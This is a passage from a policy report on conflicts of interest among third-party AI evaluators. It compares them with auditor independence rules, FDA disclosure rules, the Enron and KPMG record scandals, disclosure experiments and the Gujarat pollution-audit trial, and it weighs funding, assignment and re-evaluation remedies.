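| Who must be able to follow the file | An experienced auditor with no connection to the job | The same |
| Names and dates | Who did the work and who reviewed it, with dates | The same, plus the extent of the review |
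| Closing the file | Within 14 days of releasing the report | Normally within 60 days of the date of the report |
| Keeping the file | Seven years | Normally at least five years |
| Late changes | No deletions; additions need a date, a name and a reason | No deletions; changes need a reason, and the names and dates of those who made and reviewed them |

Britain's version is *ISA (UK) 230* (2016), which the FRC, the country's audit regulator, last updated in September 2025. British firms must close the file within 60 days. *Audit file assembly* (2024), a notice from the ICAEW, a professional body that monitors accounting firms, reported weaknesses in how some firms did this.

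Neither standard requires a hash chain or an external anchor. The accounting firm keeps its file on its own computers. The file is protected by the chance that an inspector will ask for it and by the law against tampering with it.

### Where the auditor's stakes go

The working papers may contain nothing about an auditor's shares or job offers, because AS 1215 lets a firm keep its evidence of independence in a central repository as long as the papers refer to it. The worked log and its separate register are arranged the same way. But the SEC bans many of these stakes instead of only requiring disclosure.

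The bans are in an SEC rule, *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* (17 CFR 210.2-01). Its general test resembles METR's. An accountant is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the accountant could not be impartial. The rule then lists situations in which an accountant automatically fails the test. The audit team, their managers up to the firm's chief executive, partners in the lead partner's office, and the spouses and dependents of all these people may not own a single share in the client. They may own a small part of a diversified fund that invests in the client, which is one answer to the question about index funds that Brundage and colleagues left open. The firm may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems, recruit its executives or act as its lawyer, and no fee may depend on the result.

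The SEC can excuse a firm for one person's breach if the person didn't know about it, the firm fixed it promptly, and the firm has adequate controls. For a firm with more than 500 SEC-registered clients, those controls must include a written policy requiring partners and audit staff to promptly report any employment negotiations with a client. The firm must then take them off that client's audit immediately and review all the work they did on it.

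Applied to the cases in earlier sections, the accountants' rules would work like this:

| Case | Under the SEC's rule |
|---|---|
| P-07's job offer | At one of the largest firms, P-07 would leave the team as soon as talks began, and a colleague would recheck P-07's work |
| P-12's consulting contract | If P-12 had been an employee of the client, P-12 could not help audit the period of that employment |
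| Andy's sister, who runs the company and holds his old shares | Banned, because of her job, and also because of her shares if she controls the company |
| Anthropic's shares in Goodfire, which assesses OpenAI | Allowed, unless Anthropic is a client too |
| The hope of being hired again next year | Allowed |

The rule in the first row would have taken P-07 off the team before November 3, so P-07 could not have chosen the scoring rules. It would also have required the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic to stop work on the assessment. The fourth row shows that a detailed rulebook can still miss a conflict. The SEC bans a client from investing in its auditor, but it did not write the rule with the client's rivals in mind.

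The last row is the system's weak point, because the client keeps paying the auditor. Two rules are meant to reduce the damage. The first, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, requires an *audit committee* of the company's board to approve the auditor's work in advance, so the executives who prepared the accounts do not choose who checks them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to a developer's board or a similar body, which would give the board part of the audit committee's role.

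The second rule is rotation. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit's quality must leave a client after five years and stay away for another five. Other senior partners on the audit must leave after seven years and stay away for two. Rotation limits personal loyalty, but the firm keeps the client and the fees. There is little evidence that audits get worse during a partner's term or better after a new partner takes over.

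Strict independence rules reduce the choice of auditor. In *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, the journalist Soyoung Ho (2026) reported one company chairman's complaint that the rules left no choice of auditor. The SEC is reviewing the rules, partly because private equity firms have been buying into accounting firms, but its chief accountant denies any plan to weaken them. AI evaluation has far fewer qualified firms than accounting, so adopting the same rules in full would cause a worse shortage.

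### Do auditors declare what they own?

A ban on shareholdings works only if the firm knows what its staff own. In January 1999, the SEC settled a case about PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) auditors who had owned securities of the firm's clients, and ordered an investigation of the whole firm. PwC first asked its professionals to report their own violations. Almost half of the partners, 1,301 of 2,698, reported at least one, according to The Irish Times' *PwC under scrutiny*.

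The investigators then checked those answers. They picked 200 partners and 200 other professionals at random, collected documents such as tax returns and brokerage statements, and compared the holdings with lists of PwC's clients. The results are in Lankler Siffert & Wohl's *Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2000), by the law firm that supervised the work:

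| Group | Number checked | With at least one violation they had not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 200 | 155 (77.5%) |
| Managers | 78 | 17 (21.8%) |
| Other professional staff | 122 | 0 |

The partners failed to report 1,105 violations in an exercise that the SEC had ordered, and one partner left out more than 70. Most cases seem to have come from mistakes and carelessness. Some people forgot what they owned, did not check the client list or misunderstood the rules, though at least one admitted breaking them on purpose. The rules then applied to every partner for every client, so partners could break them by owning a few shares in a company audited by colleagues they had never met in another city. The SEC has since narrowed the rules to people closer to the audit.

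PwC's leaders wrote to partners that the violations "did not in any way impair" the firm's objectivity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Leading Accounting Firm Finds Ethical Lapses*. The investigators came across no evidence that the violations affected any audit, but they had not looked for any.

For AI evaluation, the method matters as much as the result. The investigators also compared each prohibited holding with the holder's time records to see whether that person had worked for the client. This is the stake query from the worked log, run on a real firm more than 25 years ago. It worked because the investigators had the brokerage statements. If they had compared the time records only with what partners declared, they would have missed all 1,105 of those violations.

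The largest accounting firms now need an automated system to identify partners' and managers' investments that might break the rules. The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026. Its original version extended this requirement to every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies. The Center for Audit Quality (2025), an industry group, told the PCAOB that some mid-sized firms did not yet have such a system. In September the PCAOB (2026) amended parts of QC 1000, partly to cut costs, and the SEC approved the changes in November, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

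### Naming the partner and inspecting the work

Since 2017, American firms have also had to file a short public document for each audit, called Form AP, or "Auditor Reporting of Certain Audit Participants". It names the partner who led the audit and any other accounting firm that did at least 5% of the work. Anyone can search the filings by name. Each partner also has a number, like the staff codes in the worked log, but here the name is public too. A partner who changes firms gets a new number, but the new firm must also list the old number on the form, so the partner's earlier audits can still be traced. Form AP does not list the partner's stakes, since the rules are supposed to have removed the serious ones. It also doesn't record which partner or junior made a particular judgement. An outsider would need the working papers to find that out, and those stay confidential.

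PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least once every three years, and read the files of selected audits. The PCAOB reported that in about 40% of the audits reviewed in 2022, up from 29% in 2020, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate rose to 46% in 2023 and fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate the problem across all audits. Even so, each of the deficient audits had ended with a signed opinion from a firm bound by AS 1215 and the independence rules. The inspectors found the gaps by comparing the opinion with the evidence in the file, and nobody can yet do that routinely for AI evaluations.

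This may change, because the PCAOB plans to redesign its inspections around firms' systems of quality control, according to the CAQ's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*. The SEC's chief accountant thinks this could be tougher on firms. Power's warning about audits that check the controls instead of the work applies here, because the 40% figure came from examining the work.

### How Andersen destroyed the Enron papers

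Much of this system dates from the 2001 collapse of Enron, an American energy company. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. In early 2001, Andersen removed one of its own experts from Enron matters after he objected to some of Enron's accounting and Enron complained about him.

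On October 12, 2001, as Enron's accounting problems were emerging, an Andersen lawyer suggested by email reminding the Enron team of the firm's document policy, which was to keep final working papers and throw away drafts and notes. A week later, Andersen learned that the SEC was asking Enron questions. On October 23, the lead partner, David Duncan, told the team to follow the policy, and staff in Houston began shredding huge amounts of paper and deleting huge numbers of emails. They stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

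The public found out on January 10, 2002, when Andersen announced that its staff had destroyed a significant number of documents. Until then, an outsider would have had trouble noticing, because nobody outside Andersen held a list of what the files should contain. Fingerprints of the files, anchored outside the firm, could have exposed the gap but couldn't have restored the documents. Large accounting firms did review each other's quality, but at the start of January Andersen had announced a clean report from Deloitte, one of its main rivals.

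Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing the SEC, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. Jurors later said they had relied on a surviving email rather than on the shredding. In it, the same lawyer suggested changes to a memo about Enron's results, including removing her own name and words implying that Andersen had thought an Enron press release misleading. The court fined Andersen $500,000 and put it on probation for five years, but the firm had already stopped auditing listed companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

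Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB to replace the firms' reviews of each other. The Act also made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify records to obstruct a federal investigation. SEC rules under the Act now require auditors to keep emails and memos that contain conclusions or analysis about an audit, as well as the formal working papers. An AI evaluator that routinely deletes drafts and chat messages after each report should probably reconsider that policy.

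### How KPMG prepared for its inspections

At KPMG, another of the largest firms, auditors improved their files because leaked information showed which audits the PCAOB would inspect. KPMG had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections, with about twice as many criticisms as its competitors in 2014. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential information about planned inspections. Another PCAOB employee, hoping for a job at KPMG, helped to leak newer lists in 2016 and 2017. In the spring of 2016, senior partners used a list to have staff go over audits of several banks again and revise the working papers, after KPMG had already signed its opinions on those banks.

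A log of every edit might not have exposed this scheme. Firms then had 45 days to close a file, and auditors normally tidied files in that time. The editors could have entered their real names and the real dates, and the only odd pattern would have been that they worked on the audits inspectors later opened. Today's 14-day limit would have made the scheme harder. Auditors of large banks usually sign by the end of February, so most of those files would have been closed before the list reached KPMG in late March.

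The scheme came out in February 2017 because somebody inside KPMG reported it. The firm told the regulators, and in April it parted with five partners and one other employee. In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, which was less than 1% of its annual revenue in the United States. The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had cheated on internal training exams. Some had changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and a few of them passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right.

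In March 2019, a jury found a former KPMG partner and the PCAOB employee who leaked the lists guilty of fraud. An appeals court ruled in a different case in 2022 that a regulator's confidential plans are not property that someone can steal by fraud, which undercut the legal basis for those convictions.

The PCAOB employee had the same kind of stake as P-07, one level up, because the job would come from the firm under inspection. A body that inspected AI evaluators would face the same problem, because evaluators and developers would want to hire its staff for their skills. It would need a register of its inspectors' interests. Both cases also suggest that an evaluator should give its staff a safe way to report misconduct, because no outsider discovered either problem by reading the files.

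### What clinical trials record

Drug companies pay for most of the trials they use to win approval for new drugs, and usually pay the investigators, the doctors who run those trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one set of rules for a trial's computer records and another for the investigators' financial interests.

The first, Part 11 of its regulations, dates from 1997 and comes close to this report's definition of an audit trail. The computer must record the date and time whenever somebody creates, changes or deletes an entry. A change must not hide the earlier value, and the trail must be kept as long as the record it describes. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as approval or authorship. In 2003 the FDA said it would enforce the audit-trail requirement flexibly, though other rules still require investigators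 to keep accurate records.

The records required by Part 11 would not establish when P-07 chose the scoring rules, because that choice changed how the team counted the results but not the data. Medical researchers set out such choices in advance in a *statistical analysis plan*, which covers, for example, how they will handle data from patients who drop out. Under international guidelines, which the FDA has adopted, researchers should record when they finalised the plan and when they first learned which patients had received the drug. An evaluator could do the same by logging the day it finalised the rules on crashes and stray passwords and the moment it first saw a total.

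The FDA's rule on stakes, Part 54, took effect in 1999. A company that applies to sell a drug must list the investigators in its main trials. For each one who is not its own employee, it must either certify that the investigator has none of four kinds of financial interest or describe the interest and the steps taken to limit bias:

- payment that depends on the result;
- a property right in the product, such as a patent;
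- shares in the company worth more than $50,000, or any stake that has no ready market price;
- other payments of more than $25,000, beyond the cost of the trial, during the trial or the year after it.

Part 54 also covers the interests of spouses and dependent children. It does not ban any of these interests, but the FDA can respond to one by auditing the data, asking for more analysis or another study, or ignoring the trial.

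The invented team would have had nothing to declare, because a job offer is not on the list, P-12's payments ended before the testing began, and P-31 works for the developer. The thresholds spare investigators a lot of paperwork over small sums, but the four categories are about money and do not cover career stakes.

#### The inspector general's findings

In January 2009, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, reported on how well Part 54 was working. Staff had reviewed the financial information in 118 applications that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2007. Of the 29,691 investigators listed, 206 (about 0.7%) had disclosed a financial interest.

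Such a low figure could mean that few investigators had large stakes, or that many did not report them. The FDA could not tell which, partly because it had no complete list of investigators to compare with the forms. The inspector general found that 42% of the applications were missing some of the required financial information. In 31% of the applications, FDA reviewers had left no record of reviewing any financial information. In 20% of the applications with disclosed interests, neither the FDA nor the company had taken any action.

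The last figure is easy to misread, since doing nothing may be the right response to a small stake in a large trial. The 31% is harder to defend, because a reviewer who decides that a disclosure doesn't matter can record that decision in a sentence. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the reviewer read the disclosure.

The inspector general also wanted companies to submit the information before a trial began, when there was still time to replace the investigator or add a second one. The FDA agreed to improve its checks but rejected this change, so its reviewers still normally learn of an investigator's stakes after the trial is over. Readers of an AI evaluation learn of an assessor's stakes at about the same stage.

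### Three systems compared

An assessor's conflict of interest can be expensive for the company that pays for an audit or a trial. If the SEC does not accept an auditor as independent, the company may have to pay for a second audit. If the FDA ignores a trial, the drug company may have to run another. Both companies therefore have reason to ask about conflicts before the work starts. An AI developer whose evaluator turns out to have a conflict usually loses some credibility but can still sell the model.

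Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. Losing accreditation would put the auditor's business at risk, but it would affect the developer only if a law or a large customer required an accredited audit.

| | AI evaluation | Financial audit (US listed companies) | Clinical trials (for FDA approval) |
|---|---|---|---|
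| Who pays the assessor | Developers, donors or taxpayers; some assessors work unpaid | The company under audit, through its audit committee | Usually the drug company |
| Who keeps the record | The assessor and the developer, with no common retention period | The accounting firm, for seven years | The investigator and the drug company, generally for two years after approval |
| Who may read it | Whoever the contract allows; the public gets a report, sometimes with redactions | The PCAOB and the SEC; the public gets the opinion and the lead partner's name | The FDA and the drug company; the public gets summaries |
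| Which stakes are banned | No general legal ban; the voluntary AEF-1 rules out control by the developer and payment by result | Shares in the client, many jobs and services, payment by result | None under Part 54, which requires disclosure |
| Who inspects the assessor | Nobody routinely | The PCAOB, every one to three years | The FDA, at selected trial sites |
| Penalty for the assessor | Mostly loss of reputation or future work | Fines, loss of the right to audit, prison for destroying records to obstruct an investigation | Rejection of the data, a ban on running trials, prosecution for fraud |

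## Does making a conflict visible change what people do?

The FDA deals with investigators' stakes mainly through disclosure, whereas the SEC bans auditors from having many kinds of stake. A log joined to a register of interests is a form of disclosure. It could help in two ways. Readers might give less weight to an assessor with a stake, and assessors might take more care or give up the stake because others would see it. Psychologists and economists have tested both possibilities, mostly in laboratory experiments involving a few dollars. A much larger experiment, on pollution audits in India, changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

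### Advisers who disclose a conflict and then exaggerate

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students guess the value of six jars of coins. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only one of these groups had a notice about the advisers' incentive on the advice sheet.

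Cain's doctoral thesis, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives an average jar value of $18.16 for the 147 students.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
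| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $7.10 more. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, while the advice had risen by $4. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount what they hear. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. They examined both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011).

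The evidence that disclosure made advisers exaggerate is stronger than the evidence that it hurt estimators. Nearly everyone undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess towards the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied more and were less accurate. The fall in estimators' pay was also just short of statistical significance.

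Cain's thesis describes a second experiment that avoided some of these problems. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, keeping the same partner throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly when they knew of the conflict, but the advice was also more exaggerated.

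Readers may find it hard to discount for a conflict by the right amount. In another experiment in the thesis, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warnings made no significant difference, and the students' answers still followed the suggested figure. Someone who reads that P-07 had a job offer has a similar problem, because they cannot work out from the offer how many points to add to the 18%.

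Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, repeated the basic finding with 97 pairs of adults. Advisers knew that 409 dots in a grid of 900 were filled in. Their partners saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the total to within ten. The adviser earned $5 if the guess was too high, and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Advisers whose pay was secret gave advice that was 29 dots too high on average, while those who had to disclose it gave advice that was 92 too high. Partners who saw the disclosure said they trusted their advisers less but still followed the advice, overestimating by 100 dots, compared with 14 when the pay was secret.

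These experiments resemble a published evaluation report more than a full audit trail. The estimator had the advice and a glimpse of the jar but could not check the adviser's work. A reviewer with the run log, by contrast, does not have to guess how much the job offer mattered, because they can rescore the hundred runs under the other rules and get 27.5%.

### Advisers who can turn the conflict down

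Advisers could not avoid the conflict in the experiments so far, but Sah and Loewenstein let 101 advisers choose how to be paid. They could take $5 if their partner's guess was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When their choice would stay secret, 63% chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest, compared with 33% when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8, and the share of partners who guessed accurately rose from 14% to 35%.

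A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, had a similar result. Without disclosure, 39% accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 24% when it was optional. In the optional group, every adviser who refused the conflict chose to say so.

Disclosure worked because fewer advisers had a conflict, but it did not improve the advice of those who still had one. In the third experiment, advisers who took the conflict gave advice that was about 144 dots too high when it was secret and 146 too high when they had to disclose it. The disclosed group had only 14 people.

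This suggests that in the invented evaluation, disclosure would do most about stakes that assessors can refuse. P-12 could have turned down the consulting contract, and P-07 could have declined the job offer or left the team. But no outside assessor can avoid needing the developer's permission to test its next model, so the coin-jar experiment is the better guide to that stake. The size of the stake also matters. Advisers who refused the conflict in the second experiment gave up about $1.50 on average, and someone refusing an offer at four times their salary would give up a lot more.

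Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many experiments in which disclosure helps are unrealistic because they make it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. The dot experiments partly share this problem, because advisers knew the exact answer and giving any other number was a deliberate lie. An assessor choosing between two defensible scoring rules may sincerely believe in the one that suits them, and so may see no reason to avoid the conflict of interest.

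Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to the coin-jar experiment. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion offers little reassurance about AI evaluation, where assessors compete more for invitations from developers than for readers.

### Doctors' payments and auditors' names

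Outside the laboratory, the best-known disclosure scheme is Open Payments, a US government website that has listed drug and device companies' payments to named doctors since 2014. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda estimated that disclosure cut monthly payments by only about 2% on average. Payments rose significantly for 14% of the doctor-drug pairs they studied, and the fall was smaller among the doctors who had been receiving the most. An earlier study by the same researchers compared doctors on either side of the Massachusetts border after that state's disclosure law took effect in 2009. Doctors in Massachusetts wrote fewer prescriptions in the three classes of drug examined, which suggests that disclosure can affect doctors' work as well as their income.

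Patients seem to have had little to do with the effects of disclosure. Kanter and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after Open Payments began, and found no measurable rise in the share who knew whether their own doctor had taken money. Sah and Loewenstein also think disclosure mainly changes the behavior of the people it describes. They point to Washington, DC, where drug companies' marketing spending fell between 2007 and 2010 under a disclosure law, though it was unclear whether the companies or the doctors had pulled back.

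Naming auditors has had mixed results. Britain began requiring lead partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years starting in April 2008 or later. Carcello and Li (2013) found signs of better audits afterwards, including more reports in which the auditor expressed reservations, but also higher fees. The financial crisis happened at the same time, so it is harder to isolate the cause. In the United States, Cunningham and colleagues (2019) used several comparison groups to study audits before and after Form AP made partners' names public, and found no consistent evidence of improvement. One possible reason is that the people with the most power over a partner, at the firm and the regulator, already knew who had led the audit.

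### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water, and sent a report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

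Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) that the audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

#### The experiment

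The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
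- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other factories kept the old system. At the end of the second year the colleges also made unannounced checks at some of them, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

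#### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors cheated by reporting readings just under the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat checks. Auditors reported 7% of factories as over the limit, while the checks found that 59% were.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the check readings.

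Some firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new group. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, its reports for those factories were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit, so better auditors did not cause the change.

#### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, mostly because they polluted water less. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. If the researchers cap the most extreme readings, the gap shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14, but they argue against capping because those factories had long records of violations.

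The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report. When an inspector found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases. For factories less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

The regulator reformed its rules in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines required random assignment and a second check of auditors' work. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* credits the experiment with informing the change. The four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network.

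#### Why the result does not show what checking alone would do

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the repeat checks, the change that most resembles a reviewer going through a log. Every factory in the new group got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, and no factory got the checks alone. Testing every combination of four changes would take 16 groups, with about 30 factories in each, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small for that.

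There is some weaker evidence on the separate effects of the bonus and the checks. Reported pollution in the new group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that checking had an effect, since auditors of factories under the old system reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a surprise check.

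Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work, and this could outweigh the risk of an occasional check. If auditors got higher pay without checks, they could go on inventing readings. And a factory could bribe even an auditor it had not chosen, so random assignment also needs monitoring.

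### What the experiment suggests for AI evaluation

Any lesson for AI evaluation has to be inferred from a very different industry. A factory's emissions have a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, whereas many AI evaluations have neither. The Gujarat auditors often invented numbers, but none of the AI cases in this report involved that.

The conflict in Gujarat was already visible. Everyone knew who paid the auditors, and each report went to a regulator with the power to punish false ones. The regulator would have learned nothing new from a register of interests. Auditors became more honest when they no longer lost business for reporting bad results and could lose it for reporting false ones. Within the limits above, this suggests that a log of evaluation decisions would change little by itself if the developer still chose its assessors and nobody checked their work.

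| Change in Gujarat | Closest equivalent in AI evaluation | What an audit trail could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | An outside body assigns the assessor | A record of who made the assignment, and of any refusal |
| Flat pay from a central pool | A fund pays, whatever the result | A record of payments |
| Surprise repeat checks | A second team repeats or rescores part of the work | The files and reasons that the second team needs |
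| Pay for accuracy | Future work depends on how well earlier results held up | A history of each assessor's results |

A provenance record would matter most for the third row. A college could repeat a water sample with its own equipment, but repeating an AI evaluation requires the exact model version, prompts, budget and scoring rules. A stored model stays the same, which gives AI evaluation an advantage over the pollution checks in Gujarat, where a factory's pollution may change in the days between two visits.

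### Do developers act on what evaluators find?

The factories cleaned up only where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty. AI developers face fewer penalties, so better evaluations may not change what they do. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the first large count of how developers respond to evaluations. It covers 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

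The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings that might point to a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks, and 179 of them met stricter criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted if the company took a concrete step, such as adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

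The 86% can include warnings that developers acted on, because a company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would still be counted. Developers may have good reasons not to publicize a weakness they have just fixed. The figure does show how seldom outsiders can confirm that a developer acted on a warning. One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, so he had already argued for stronger outside scrutiny.

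The study counts only findings that evaluators published, so it would miss any that a developer kept from the public. Charnock and colleagues warn that some agreements for embedded evaluators could include an exit clause letting the developer withhold an adverse finding and reveal only that a review took place.

The easiest remedy would be to keep the log open after the evaluation ends. Each adverse finding would get an entry for the developer's response, with a date, the name of the person responsible and a link to any later retest. An entry still blank after 90 days would be easy to notice, but the developer could leave it blank unless a regulator or a large customer cared.

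### Changing the stake itself

Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control what is assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Several proposals would take some of these choices away from the companies.

#### A pooled fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the 2025 spending levels they cite, from $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. They compare this to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to avoid breaking competition law, and assessors would rotate between companies.

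Paying assessors from a shared fund would remove the direct payment from a developer to its assessor. Duflo and colleagues tested a slightly different arrangement, in which the pool came from money raised for the study and the factories did not pay for their own audits. If AI companies' contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked its evaluations could stop contributing, and the fund's managers would know this. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, set up the fund. A compulsory levy would avoid both problems, but it would require a law.

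#### Assignment by a third party

If a fund chose assessors at its own discretion, the assessors would have to please the fund. Drawing them by lottery from a list of qualified assessors would prevent this, and would also stop developers from picking lenient ones. Licensing could supply the list. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by a federally licensed organisation.

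The main objection is that expertise is scarce. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and they did broadly similar work. AI evaluators specialise, and a specialist in biological risks can't simply replace a specialist in hacking. With two or three qualified candidates for each subject, a developer could easily guess who would be assigned. Duflo and colleagues also note that assignments should last longer than a year when an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. That probably applies to a frontier developer's internal systems, but a long assignment gives friendships time to form.

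#### Random re-evaluation

After assessors had delivered their results, an outside body could choose a fifth of all evaluations at random and have another team repeat them. An assessor who distorted one report would have a 20% chance of having it checked. One who distorted five would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

Chance differences make this harder. If two honest teams each ran the invented test a hundred times on a model that succeeds 20% of the time, their results could easily differ by up to 11 percentage points through luck. A nine-point gap between P-07's 18% and a second team's 27% could therefore be due to chance. The second team could avoid most of this problem by rescoring the original hundred transcripts without knowing the total. It would then be checking the choice of rules, which P-07's stake could have influenced.

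Rescoring is also cheaper. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating one such assessment in five would add an average of about five and a half person-weeks of work to each. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was nearly double what factories had been paying. The researchers tentatively estimated that the whole reform cost $1,300 per factory and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300, but they stress that the figures rest on strong assumptions. Nobody has a comparable estimate of what a more accurate AI evaluation is worth.

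#### Security

Every additional team that sees an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes how evaluators' need for access conflicts with companies' need to protect proprietary systems. Companies often resolve this conflict in their own favour. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable.

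Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis. A team that only rescores transcripts would not need access to the model, though transcripts of a hacking or biology test may themselves be dangerous to share. Developers will also want to vet assessors chosen by lottery. An unlimited veto would let developers choose their own assessors again, so a sensible rule might allow them to refuse only for stated security reasons and require each refusal to be logged.

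### Has anyone tested a log on AI assessors?

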